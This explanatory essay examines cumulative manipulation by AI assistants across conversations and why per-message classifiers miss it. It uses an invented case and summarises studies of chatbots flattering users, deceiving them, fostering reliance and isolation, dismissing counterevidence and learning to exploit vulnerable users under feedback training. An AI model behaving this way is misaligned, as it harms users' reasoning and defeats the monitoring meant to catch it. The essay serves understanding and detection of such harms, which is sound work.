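# Cumulative manipulation across conversations and sessions, and why message-by-message detection misses it

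## What cumulative manipulation is and what a message classifier does

Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or weakening their reasoning instead of giving them reasons. Cumulative manipulation happens across a series of messages or conversations and may not be visible in any one of them. It is a practical concern with AI assistants because a person may talk to the same assistant for months, while a common safeguard, the per-message classifier, scores only one message at a time.

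An invented case illustrates cumulative manipulation. In early March a woman called Marta asks an assistant to help her word a complaint to her manager about unpaid overtime. The assistant drafts a firm, polite email and adds that her frustration makes sense. A week later she mentions that her sister thinks she is overreacting, and the assistant correctly points out that her sister has never seen the rota. Then a friend suggests talking to a union representative. The assistant says this is a good idea and offers to go through the facts with her first so that the meeting goes well, but she never books the meeting. By mid-April she describes ordinary scheduling emails as part of "the pattern", a label the assistant had suggested to keep her notes tidy, and she checks every reply to her manager with the assistant before sending it. In May she asks the assistant whether to resign, without having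 discussed it with her sister, her friend or anyone else, and it gives her a balanced list of considerations.

A reviewer who read any single reply would approve it, and some of the replies are good advice. Marta may be right about her manager. But by May she has only one adviser left, and she now thinks about her job in the terms that adviser gave her.

### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

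The most useful definitions for a case like this come from Google DeepMind's *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which divides persuasive output into rational and manipulative. Rationally persuasive output is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is likely to change them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways that degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation, but output that plays on someone's guilt can also be manipulative even if it contains no false statements.

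They then separate process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulative means do to a person's autonomy or reasoning, whatever happens afterwards. Outcome harm is what follows from the changed belief or action. Rational persuasion does no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm, as when an assistant gives someone honest arguments for a healthier diet and the person develops an eating disorder. Manipulation always does process harm and may also do outcome harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction in experiments with human participants. In that paper, outcome harm depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the change goes against the person's interest. The paper also notes that the EU's AI Act focuses on outcomes, since it prohibits manipulative techniques only where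 they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

When influence is slow, its process is usually the only thing anyone can examine in time. In April, we can ask whether Marta's view of her manager changed because she learned something, even though nobody knows yet whether she will regret resigning. El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process partly because, over a prolonged interaction, persuasion can advance in steps too small to notice.

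The two kinds of influence are hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a fitness coach who cites solid health evidence and shames the client's body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes researchers as divided over how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Philosophers have not settled the question either. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, sorts the main theories into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It notes that a strict reading of "bypassing" would cover little beyond hypnosis and an idealised kind of subliminal advertising. That reading would exclude nagging, guilt trips and making someone doubt her own judgment so that she relies on yours, the last of which is close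 to what worries people about assistants. Defining manipulation as "bypassing or weakening" reason would include these tactics.

Cumulative manipulation by an assistant can follow three slow patterns, and Marta's spring has a little of each:

- A shift of framing changes the assumptions and vocabulary within which a person discusses a question, as when scheduling emails become "the pattern".
- Growing reliance means that the person routes more decisions or emotional needs through the assistant.
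- Isolation is a decline in the other people and sources the person consults.

Each of these changes can happen without manipulation. People change their vocabulary for good reasons, and they drop bad advisers. A change is manipulative when it results from weakening the person's reasoning.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, describes how small distortions might compound. Someone who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that reflect the distortion, and makes the next decision from there. The researchers argue that this could happen but did not measure it. Privacy restrictions limited them to single chat transcripts, so they could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

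### Whether anyone has to intend it

Nobody planned what happened to Marta, so on some views it was not manipulation, because manipulation requires a goal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Akbulut and colleagues include the word "deliberately" in their definition.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) breaks manipulation into four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The distinction between incentives and intent matters most here. An analyst looks for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph of the system's decisions, the things those decisions affect, and the system's reward. The system has an incentive to control a variable if a path runs from its decision, through that variable, to the reward. For example, if the reward is a user's rating and the rating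 depends on the user's mood or opinions, the path exists even if the system has no plan to influence them. Intent requires more than an incentive. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) adopts a functional test, on which a system intends an effect if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. This test separates purposeful manipulation from incidental manipulation.

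The opposing view counts the incidental kind as manipulation too. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that indifference is the best criterion. According to Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, manipulators are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. Someone who uses guilt because it works, without caring whether it is warranted, is manipulating even if they have no scheme. This account fits language models rather well, because a training process that keeps whichever replies people liked does so regardless of whether those replies gave anyone a reason.

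*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests a related legal approach of imputing intention to an AI system from its designers' aims, the product's purpose, or effects that someone should have foreseen, as negligence law does. Its example of foreseeable harm is cumulative. When a platform keeps people scrolling, they leave a load of laundry undone today and lose years over time.

Dropping intent from the definition makes it broader. It might then cover a new friend whose company slowly crowds out your old ones, even though the word "manipulation" blames somebody. The broader definition still seems worth using for detection, because a transcript doesn't record goals, and Marta's position in May is the same whether or not anything was aiming at it. But under this definition, a flagged conversation is not evidence that a model was scheming.

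### Why training can reward it

Training can cause this drift even if nobody plans it. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Much of that signal has traditionally come from people's judgments of single replies. A reply that agrees with the user is rewarded immediately, while any harm appears weeks later and no one traces it back to the reply. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) adds that product incentives encourage the same drift, because retention is easier to measure than long-run well-being.

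The best demonstration in 2024 was a laboratory experiment. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use in users who wanted encouragement and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. In a therapy-like setting, they made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to identify those users from background details and behaved properly with the rest. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree or flatter regardless of accuracy, often showed no change. Filtering the training data with a second model stopped the lies about bookings, but the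 trained model began talking users out of booking instead, which is harder to spot.

The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so this was not cumulative manipulation. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became too unstable to produce significantly more harm than the short conversations had.

Later evidence comes from real users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, combined with other changes, weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the model. OpenAI began withdrawing the update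 within days. In an earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Two Meta papers describe training chatbots to increase positive reactions and engagement. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a reply would get a heart reaction and used the prediction as part of the reward. In a live test, the most aggressive version drew 28% more hearts. When optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and its helpfulness and safety scores declined. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Engagement was the stated target, and seven of eight releases after launch raised it. But the team decided against training directly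 on predicted thumbs-ups because users tend to give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the predictor learns to favour flattery.

All of these signals are still attached to single replies. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model for Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. The model predicts 39 aspects of user behaviour, including whether the person returns within a set number of days, which gives it an objective that spans sessions, unlike the 2024 experiments. In simulation, rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95% of the gain in predicted retention from the full 26-signal mixture, and more than rewarding predicted return directly. The simulated users also wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues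 interpret as people disclosing less rather than feeling better. They say the retention predictor ranks the options correctly but doesn't get the size of the differences right, so the 95% figure is imprecise, though the ranking is concerning on its own.

They released the balanced mixture, rather than the agreement-only version, to about 6,700 users for three weeks. It raised next-day return by 2.15 percentage points over the existing model and also increased markers of insight and positive feeling. Returning to a support service may well be good for people, and Zhu and colleagues argue that people cannot benefit unless they return.

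The pull towards agreeable, habit-forming replies exists in real products, and Sharma and colleagues found that users rated potentially disempowering conversations above the baseline. None of this work measured whether anyone's framing of issues changed or whether anyone stopped consulting other advisers.

### What a per-message classifier takes in and puts out

Anyone trying to detect such influence has to choose a unit to analyze. The smallest is the message, a single text from either the user or the assistant. A turn is a user's message together with the assistant's reply. A conversation is one continuous thread of turns, and it usually coincides with a session, which is one sitting at the keyboard. The largest is the user, meaning all of one person's conversations.

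A per-message classifier is a model that labels or scores one message, sometimes with a few earlier messages as context. Meta's heart predictor is a well-documented example. Its input is the reply, the user's latest prompt and up to ten turns of history. To build it, Han and colleagues took a language model with eight billion parameters and replaced its last layer, which normally picks the next word, with one for yes-or-no classification. Such a classifier converts its raw score z into a probability with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training on a million labelled examples pushes p towards 1 for replies that got a heart and towards 0 for the others. The same method produces a manipulation classifier if the label is "an annotator judged this reply manipulative" instead of "a user left a heart".

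A developer can also skip the training and prompt a general-purpose model to judge. For one of their filters, Williams and colleagues had a judge model rate harm from 1 to 5 and removed every training conversation that scored above 2.

That cut-off is the threshold, t, which someone has to choose. The system flags a message when p is at least t. Lowering t catches more harmful messages but also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless messages that get flagged. How much a given false positive rate matters depends on the base rate, the share of all screened messages that are harmful. Hearts appear on roughly 0.1% of messages in Meta's data. If manipulative replies were equally rare, a classifier that caught every one of them with a false positive rate of 1% would raise about eleven flags per thousand messages, and ten of the eleven would be mistakes.

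Suppose the classifier scores the March reply about Marta's sister. Its input is that reply plus any earlier messages in the same conversation, which Marta had opened that morning. If it outputs 0.04 against a threshold of 0.5, the reply passes, as it should, because the statement was true and kindly put. When Marta opens a new conversation the following week, the classifier starts again with an empty history, so it has no record of the score or of what was said about her sister.

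## How small, acceptable messages add up to a changed belief

A person can become confident of something false after hearing only true statements, if the speaker chooses which truths to mention. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how this could happen with an AI assistant, using a mathematical model. They built the model to explain extreme cases, in which people left long chatbot conversations convinced of outlandish things, but the math applies equally to milder beliefs, such as Marta's view of her manager.

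The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian. She holds her belief as a probability and revises it exactly as much as she thinks each new piece of evidence warrants. If a chatbot can mislead even her, lazy or wishful thinking can't fully explain why people are misled.

### One round of the conversation

The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

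1. The user voices an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her belief. At 70% confidence that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of rounds.
2. The bot draws two facts that she can't see. Since vaccines are safe, each fact points towards safety with probability 3/5 and towards danger with probability 2/5. In a world where vaccines were dangerous, these probabilities would be the other way round.
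3. The bot picks one fact to report. With probability π it behaves sycophantically and makes whichever report will most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it is impartial and truthfully reports one of the two at random.
4. The user updates her belief using Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

A headline about a child's severe allergic reaction is a misleading fact because it is true and relevant but supports the wrong answer. The bot doesn't have the right answer and its only objective is to validate the latest message, so any false belief that builds up is a by-product. In the terms used earlier, this is incidental influence.

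Chandra and colleagues compare two sycophantic bots and two kinds of user. The hallucinating bot can invent the fact it reports, while the factual bot has to choose between the two true facts it drew. The naive user takes every report as impartial. The informed user knows that the bot may be flattering her and estimates how often it does so as the conversation goes on.

### How selected truths add up

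Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A fact pointing towards danger has probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so the naive user multiplies her odds on "dangerous" by 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5. That takes her from even odds to 1.5 to 1, or from 50% to 60%. A fact pointing towards safety divides the odds by 1.5 and cancels one of the others. Only the net number of confirming facts, n, therefore matters:

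odds on the falsehood = 1.5ⁿ

Three net facts bring her to 77%, six to 92%, and the twelfth takes her past 99%.

Now suppose she says in every round that vaccines are dangerous. An impartial bot reports a fact on her side 40% of the time, so she moves an average of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 net facts per round towards the truth. A factual sycophant can confirm her view unless both of its facts point towards safety, which happens in 3/5 × 3/5 = 36% of rounds. It confirms her view in the other 64%, so she moves an average of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 net facts per round towards the falsehood. The 99% line lies at about 11.3 net facts, so reaching it takes about 11.3 ÷ 0.28, or 41 rounds. A hallucinating sycophant can confirm her view every time, so it needs only twelve.

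This calculation assumes that the user never voices the other opinion and that the bot is sycophantic in every round. In the full model she voices each opinion as often as she believes it, and when she says that vaccines are safe, the factual sycophant supports that too, in 84% of rounds. If p is her current belief in the falsehood, the average movement towards it is

0.28p − 0.68(1 − p) = 0.96p − 0.68

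which is positive only when p is above about 71%. At 50% it comes to −0.20, the same as with an impartial bot. So an undecided user who talks to a factual sycophant is, on average, heading for the truth. But if she happens to hear three net misleading facts early on, she is at 77%, and from there the average movement is in the wrong direction.

The tipping point rises as the bot flatters less often, from about 80% when π is 0.7 to 92% when π is 0.5. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier tests that place real models in that range, but they treat the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

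### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood at any point.

With a naive user and a hallucinating sycophant, the rate of spirals was close to zero at π = 0 and rose to one half at π = 1. At π = 1, the bot's reports carry no information about the world, and the user's own early opinions determine what she ends up believing. Even π = 0.1 raised the rate significantly. To separate the effect of flattery from that of fabrication, the researchers also tested a bot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophant did at every value of π above zero.

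Restricting the sycophant to true facts made spirals rarer for the naive user. Their rate still rose with π, and at π = 0.1 it was already significantly above the impartial baseline.

Informed users did much better with both bots. When the hallucinating bot flattered them very often, they noticed and discounted what it told them, and their belief stayed near 50%. Their rate of spiralling therefore peaked at moderate levels of sycophancy and declined from π = 0.6 upwards. The factual bot misled informed users more often than the hallucinating bot did, and its effect was significant from π = 0.2 upwards. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selected truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions.

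That trace can be faint, as the numbers above show. Suppose again that the user keeps saying vaccines are dangerous. An impartial bot would confirm her view in 60% of rounds if she were right, and a factual sycophant would confirm it in 64% if she were wrong. She could tell the two situations apart by arguing the opposite for a while, but she has little reason to try once she is sure of her opinion. If she did, the impartial bot would support that opposite view in 40% of rounds and the sycophant in 84%.

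Suspicion doesn't always help real people either. Eugene Torres, an accountant, started using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. His transcripts show that he came to suspect the chatbot of flattery, yet his delusion kept getting worse.

### Whether people update like this

Nobody is an ideal Bayesian, and real people can be less vulnerable than the ideal Bayesian user that Chandra and colleagues model. They go too far in arguing that this user sets an upper bound on how robust people can be. Someone who ignores whatever a chatbot tells her will never spiral, although she won't learn anything from it either. Strong prior opinions also protect people. A user who starts at 10% belief in the falsehood needs 17 net facts instead of 12, and at first she rarely voices the false view.

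But mild stubbornness only slows the process. If the persistent user in the 41-round calculation gave each fact half its proper weight, she would need about 81 rounds.

The model is useful even if people aren't exact Bayesian reasoners, as long as they grow more confident when someone shows them examples chosen to fit their view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested this on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them over three rounds, with an AI agent supplying further examples. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 also suggests narrower rules such as "increasing by two". If the agent responds to that guess with 8-10-12, the example is valid but can't reveal the mistake, because it fits both rules.

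When the examples came from a fixed list of random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% when GPT-5.1 chose the examples with its default behaviour. Average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 in the GPT-5.1 group and fell by 56.8 in the random group. Results were much the same when GPT-5.1 was explicitly instructed to confirm people's guesses, so its ordinary helpfulness was enough to produce the effect.

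The task was a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake. More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, which makes the confidence gap less certain than the gap in discovery. The results are still in the direction the theory predicts. Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that, across a population of Bayesian users, this kind of feedback does not change the average belief, while each user becomes more confident in her first guess. A survey of average opinion could therefore miss the effect entirely.

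Conspiracy theories are closer to beliefs that people care about. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure of and GPT-4o then argued for it. Belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100. In a separate study, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, and the rise shrank to 4.6 points. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

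About 6% of the model's claims for the conspiracies were still plainly false, but belief also rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model misled people with selected truths, by leaving out context or placing true claims side by side so that they implied a false one. GPT-4o was instructed to persuade in this experiment, whereas the sycophant in the simulations only follows the user. The experiment supports the claim that selected facts can change beliefs, but it doesn't show how often an assistant without such instructions would select facts that way.

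People also respond to facts that count against what they believe. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined conversations in which an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories. The effect persisted when the researchers told the AI to inform rather than persuade, and when they replaced the dialogue with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when the AI had to argue without facts and evidence. So people respond to evidence enough that the Bayesian model roughly describes them, although they differ a good deal. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in either direction, and frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

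### How the framing shifts

The Bayesian model assumes that the user and bot agree from the start on how strongly each fact bears on the question. In real conversations, the user's view of this can change. An email moving Marta's shift is about as likely to come from a disorganised manager as from a hostile one, so it shouldn't change her opinion. Once she sees such emails as part of "the pattern", each one looks like a small piece of evidence. If she gives each email the same weight as a fact in the model, a dozen will raise her confidence from 50% to above 99%, even if the assistant supplies none of them.

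The label affects the assistant too. A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so a phrase it offered in the second turn to keep some notes tidy can later serve as an established description of the situation. The user reads the same history and uses the same words in her next question.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how far accumulated text can move a model's stated opinions by asking models the same questions before and after an activity. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. The effects were generally smaller without a determined opponent. Six models changed between 7% and 27% of their answers on political questions after reading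 long political texts, and between 2% and 11% after doing their own research on the web.

Geng and colleagues then tested which parts of the texts caused the shift. For each question, they removed up to 200 of the sentences closest to it in meaning and had the model read the rest. After conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its answer in 83% to 90% of cases, however many sentences were removed. After progressive texts, the rate was less stable and fell to 53% with 200 sentences removed. Showing the models only the relevant sentences didn't reliably reproduce the full effect. The researchers conclude that the shift comes mainly from a text's broad framing rather than from particular facts in it. This evidence is suggestive, because the analysis covered six texts, ten questions and two models, and closeness in meaning is an imperfect guide to which sentences matter to the argument.

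A more direct test used a long conversation, whereas much of the earlier safety research had looked at general therapeutic quality or at crisis detection in a single turn (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Delusion*). For *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) built a history of 116 turns in which a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually became convinced, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that reality is a computer simulation. The researchers then presented this history to five models as if it were their own conversation and followed it with prompts such as a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication. They compared the replies with those the models gave after only the first 50 turns, or with no history.

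Human raters scored how risky each reply was on a scale from 0 to 3. GPT-4o averaged 0.77 with no history, 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after all 116. Its vocabulary also changed as the history grew. With no history it denied having any consciousness. After 50 turns it was using "glitches" and "layers of reality" as shared terms, and with the full history it answered as "Anima", the persona from the transcript, and described itself as an emergent mind. The main problem was that GPT-4o accepted the user's premises, not that it flattered him. Its praise of him was mild, and its replies were the least warm of the five models'.

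Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier as the history grew, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly when they had more of the conversation. The test used one invented history and, in nearly every case, a single reply per prompt, and newer models have since replaced these. Still, the results show that a model can treat a long, skewed conversation as a sign that something is wrong instead of going along with it.

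### Corrections that fade

*Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, November 2026) tested ways to correct an assistant that has drifted, using Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen with simulated users who made delusional claims. The simplest intervention told the model at the fourth turn to be honest. Another told it that its engagement had made the user more confident, and another had it assess its own conduct partway through. Each produced explicit pushback, but within a few turns, once the simulated user had returned to the original theme, the models were affirming the claims again.

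The models had the knowledge to do better, since they criticised the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them outside the conversation. Neither stating that the user was a senior professional nor removing the emotional content had a clear effect. Luthra favours the explanation that the model conditions on its own earlier validating turns, which outweigh one brief correction, but this is untested. The samples were small, most of the interventions ran on Haiku alone, and Luthra gives the Haiku version as 5.5 in some places and 4.5 in another.

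Chat logs from real users give the explanation some independent support. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people, most of them members of a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each endorsement raised the odds of another, and how quickly that influence wore off.

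The user's messages had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted somewhat longer. The chatbot's effect on itself lasted longest, taking two and a half turns to halve. At that rate, if the chatbot endorses a delusion in every turn, the combined effect of its messages grows to about four times that of a single message. On average, the accumulated influence of its earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion.

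A single correction has to outweigh that backlog, which would explain what Luthra saw. But the analysis is correlational, and a common cause could produce successive messages. A topic that runs for several turns would also make each message resemble the previous one. All 19 people had had bad experiences, so we can't infer from the results how often ordinary conversations develop this way.

Models hold up much better against simple factual errors. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which someone repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation, for example that a square has five sides. Seven models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. A model can check a 
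simple factual claim, but it usually has nothing definite to check in a user's interpretation of her own life.

### Evidence from elsewhere

The simulated user hears only from the bot, which is a bigger departure from real life than her perfect reasoning. Most people also read the news and talk to friends. The model lets us estimate how much that helps. An impartially chosen fact from elsewhere moves the user by an average of 0.20 net facts towards the truth. If the persistent user hears one such fact for every report from a factual sycophant, her drift towards the falsehood falls from 0.28 to 0.08 per round, and she takes about 140 rounds to reach 99% instead of 41. With two outside facts per round, she drifts back towards the truth.

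Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) reach a compatible result with a different model in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*. In their model, the user's opinion can settle into either of two stable states, one of them delusional. Outside information can move her out of the delusional state only if it is strong and authentic enough to overcome the feedback that holds her there.

There is experimental evidence that a correction can undo this kind of persuasion. After GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them and used a second instance of the model to rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 15.4 points, to below its level before the first conversation. The correction came immediately after one short conversation and openly identified the earlier source as unreliable.

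Someone who has spent months with an assistant may not receive outside evidence so directly. When a friend objects, she may ask the assistant what the objection means, describing it in the vocabulary she and the assistant have developed. She may also have fewer friends left to object, and so fewer sources of independent evidence. Torres, for example, cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice.

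## How reliance grows and other advisers drop out

Outside evidence protects someone from a flattering assistant only while she keeps hearing it. In the calculation above, two independent facts for every report from the assistant brought the user back towards the truth, while one only slowed her drift away from it. Losing one of two outside sources can therefore change what she ends up believing, and an assistant can contribute to that loss without criticizing anyone.

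It can happen in five steps:

1. The assistant is available at any hour and mostly affirms what the person says.
2. Asking it is easy and pleasant, so she brings it more of her decisions.
3. It claims to understand her unusually well, or its replies give that impression.
4. She consults other people less, since she often has an answer before she sees them.
5. Fewer people are left to contradict the assistant, so its view meets less resistance the next time.

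The first step requires no misconduct. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, point out that users of companion chatbots don't have to worry about annoying the chatbot or being judged for coming back so often. Marta's sister, by contrast, might well get annoyed at hearing about the manager for the fifth time.

Extreme versions of the later steps appear in the chat logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. One user began by asking a chatbot for career advice, came to use it as the main place to work through their thoughts, mostly about spiritual life and romance, and eventually started planning a wedding with one of the characters it was playing. Another user was discussing AI sentience with a chatbot and brought it articles and accounts from people they knew as counterevidence. The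 chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because of what they had discovered. This user still had people who disagreed, but asked the chatbot to assess their objections.

### What each step leaves in the text

| Step | Signs that can appear in the text | What the text usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Available and affirming | Praise, agreement, frequent messages | How available and patient other people are |
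| More decisions | More requests for advice, drafts she checks before sending | Decisions she makes without the assistant |
| Special understanding | Comparisons with other people, such as "I'm the only one who gets you" | A feeling of being understood that no sentence claims |
| Others consulted less | Complaints of loneliness, reports of quarrels | Calls she doesn't make, people she no longer mentions |
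| Less contradiction | Objections that the assistant explains away | Objections that nobody raises |

The signs get fainter as the process advances. A classifier can score a sentence of praise, but it can't find in any single message that a user has stopped mentioning someone. Marta mentions her sister and her friend in the spring, and by May she mentions neither.

A reviewer with access to all her conversations could count the people she mentions in each and treat a falling count as a warning. The warning would be rough, because the count measures what she tells the assistant rather than whom she talks to. She may phone her sister every night without mentioning it, or mention her sister more often because they have fallen out.

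Reliance poses a similar problem. The logs record how many decisions Marta brought to the assistant but not how many she made without it, so nobody can work out what share of her decisions involved it. Someone who starts a new job may ask for far more advice simply because she has more to decide.

Advice to talk to other people doesn't rule out isolation either. A classifier for isolation would count it in the assistant's favor that it approved of Marta's union meeting, even though its offer to prepare with her first may have helped delay the meeting.

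### Nineteen chat logs from people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues analysed logs from the same 19 people as Mehta and colleagues did. The participants supplied 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067, and two people accounted for almost half of the total. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

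The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the messages on these codes from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes, and some required a 9. The researchers gave the model only the message it was scoring and the three before it, so it was a per-message classifier.

Three of the codes bear directly on isolation:

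- *Unique connection* applies when the chatbot explicitly contrasts itself with others and suggests that it has a special bond with the user. "You're my everything" doesn't count unless it comes with a comparison.
- *Dismissed counterevidence* applies when the chatbot explains away credible evidence, for instance with ad hoc excuses or by moving the goalposts. In one example, a chatbot told a user that a failed test did not count against an idea because they were still in "Phase 1". A balanced weighing of the evidence doesn't count.
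- *Expressed isolation* applies when the user says outright that they feel alone, misunderstood or cut off. Working from home doesn't count, and neither does having been lonely in the past.

The table gives the rates for these codes and three others. Each rate is an average across participants, so the heaviest users don't dominate it. The last column shows how often a majority of human raters agreed when the model found a match.

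| Code | Average share of messages | Participants with at least five | Matches that humans confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 19 | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 18 | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% of chatbot messages | 14 | 11 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims a unique connection | 7.7% of chatbot messages | 17 | 7 of 11 |
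| Chatbot dismisses counterevidence | 2.7% of chatbot messages | 16 | No matches to check |
| User expresses isolation | 1.6% of user messages | 16 | 9 of 10 |

To test the model's labels, the researchers checked 20 messages for each code, 560 in all. The model had picked out half of them, and the other half were random. Three people rated each message. Agreement between the model and the human majority was 0.566 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The human raters' agreement with one another was 0.613 on a related statistic, so even careful people often differ on these judgments.

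The model seldom missed matches that the humans found, but it reported many that they didn't. Among the 280 random messages, it reported 49 matches, while the human majority found 25. The true rates for many codes are therefore probably lower than the published ones. The figure for dismissed counterevidence has almost no support, since the human majority found no instance in the 20 messages they checked. Unfortunately, this is the code closest to the last step of the process.

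Expressed isolation is among the most reliable codes but also one of the rarer ones, even though some of these people had damaged their relationships and careers. The code applies when users say they are lonely. Marta would never trigger it, because she feels well advised rather than lonely.

### What goes with longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also asked whether certain messages predict that a conversation will go on for longer. For each code they fitted the regression

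log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed)

where "code present" is 1 if the message matches the code and 0 otherwise. Raising e to the power β₁ gives the ratio between the expected remaining lengths with and without the code, at the same relative position. When either side expressed romantic interest, the remaining conversation was more than twice as long on average. When the chatbot claimed or implied sentience, it was more than 50% longer.

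This result means that romantic messages and claims of sentience are more common in long conversations. It does not show that declarations of love keep people talking, because the regression holds constant the fraction of the conversation completed. A message halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 still to come, while one halfway through a conversation of 20 has ten, so the regression in effect compares long conversations with short ones.

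There are several possible explanations for that. The chatbot's declarations may hold people's attention. People who talk for hours may eventually reach intimate subjects, and romantic roleplay may take a lot of messages. The regression has no term for the individual participant, so a few people who like both romance and long conversations could produce much of the effect. Users also prompted some of these messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages. The researchers present the result as a correlation that could run either way.

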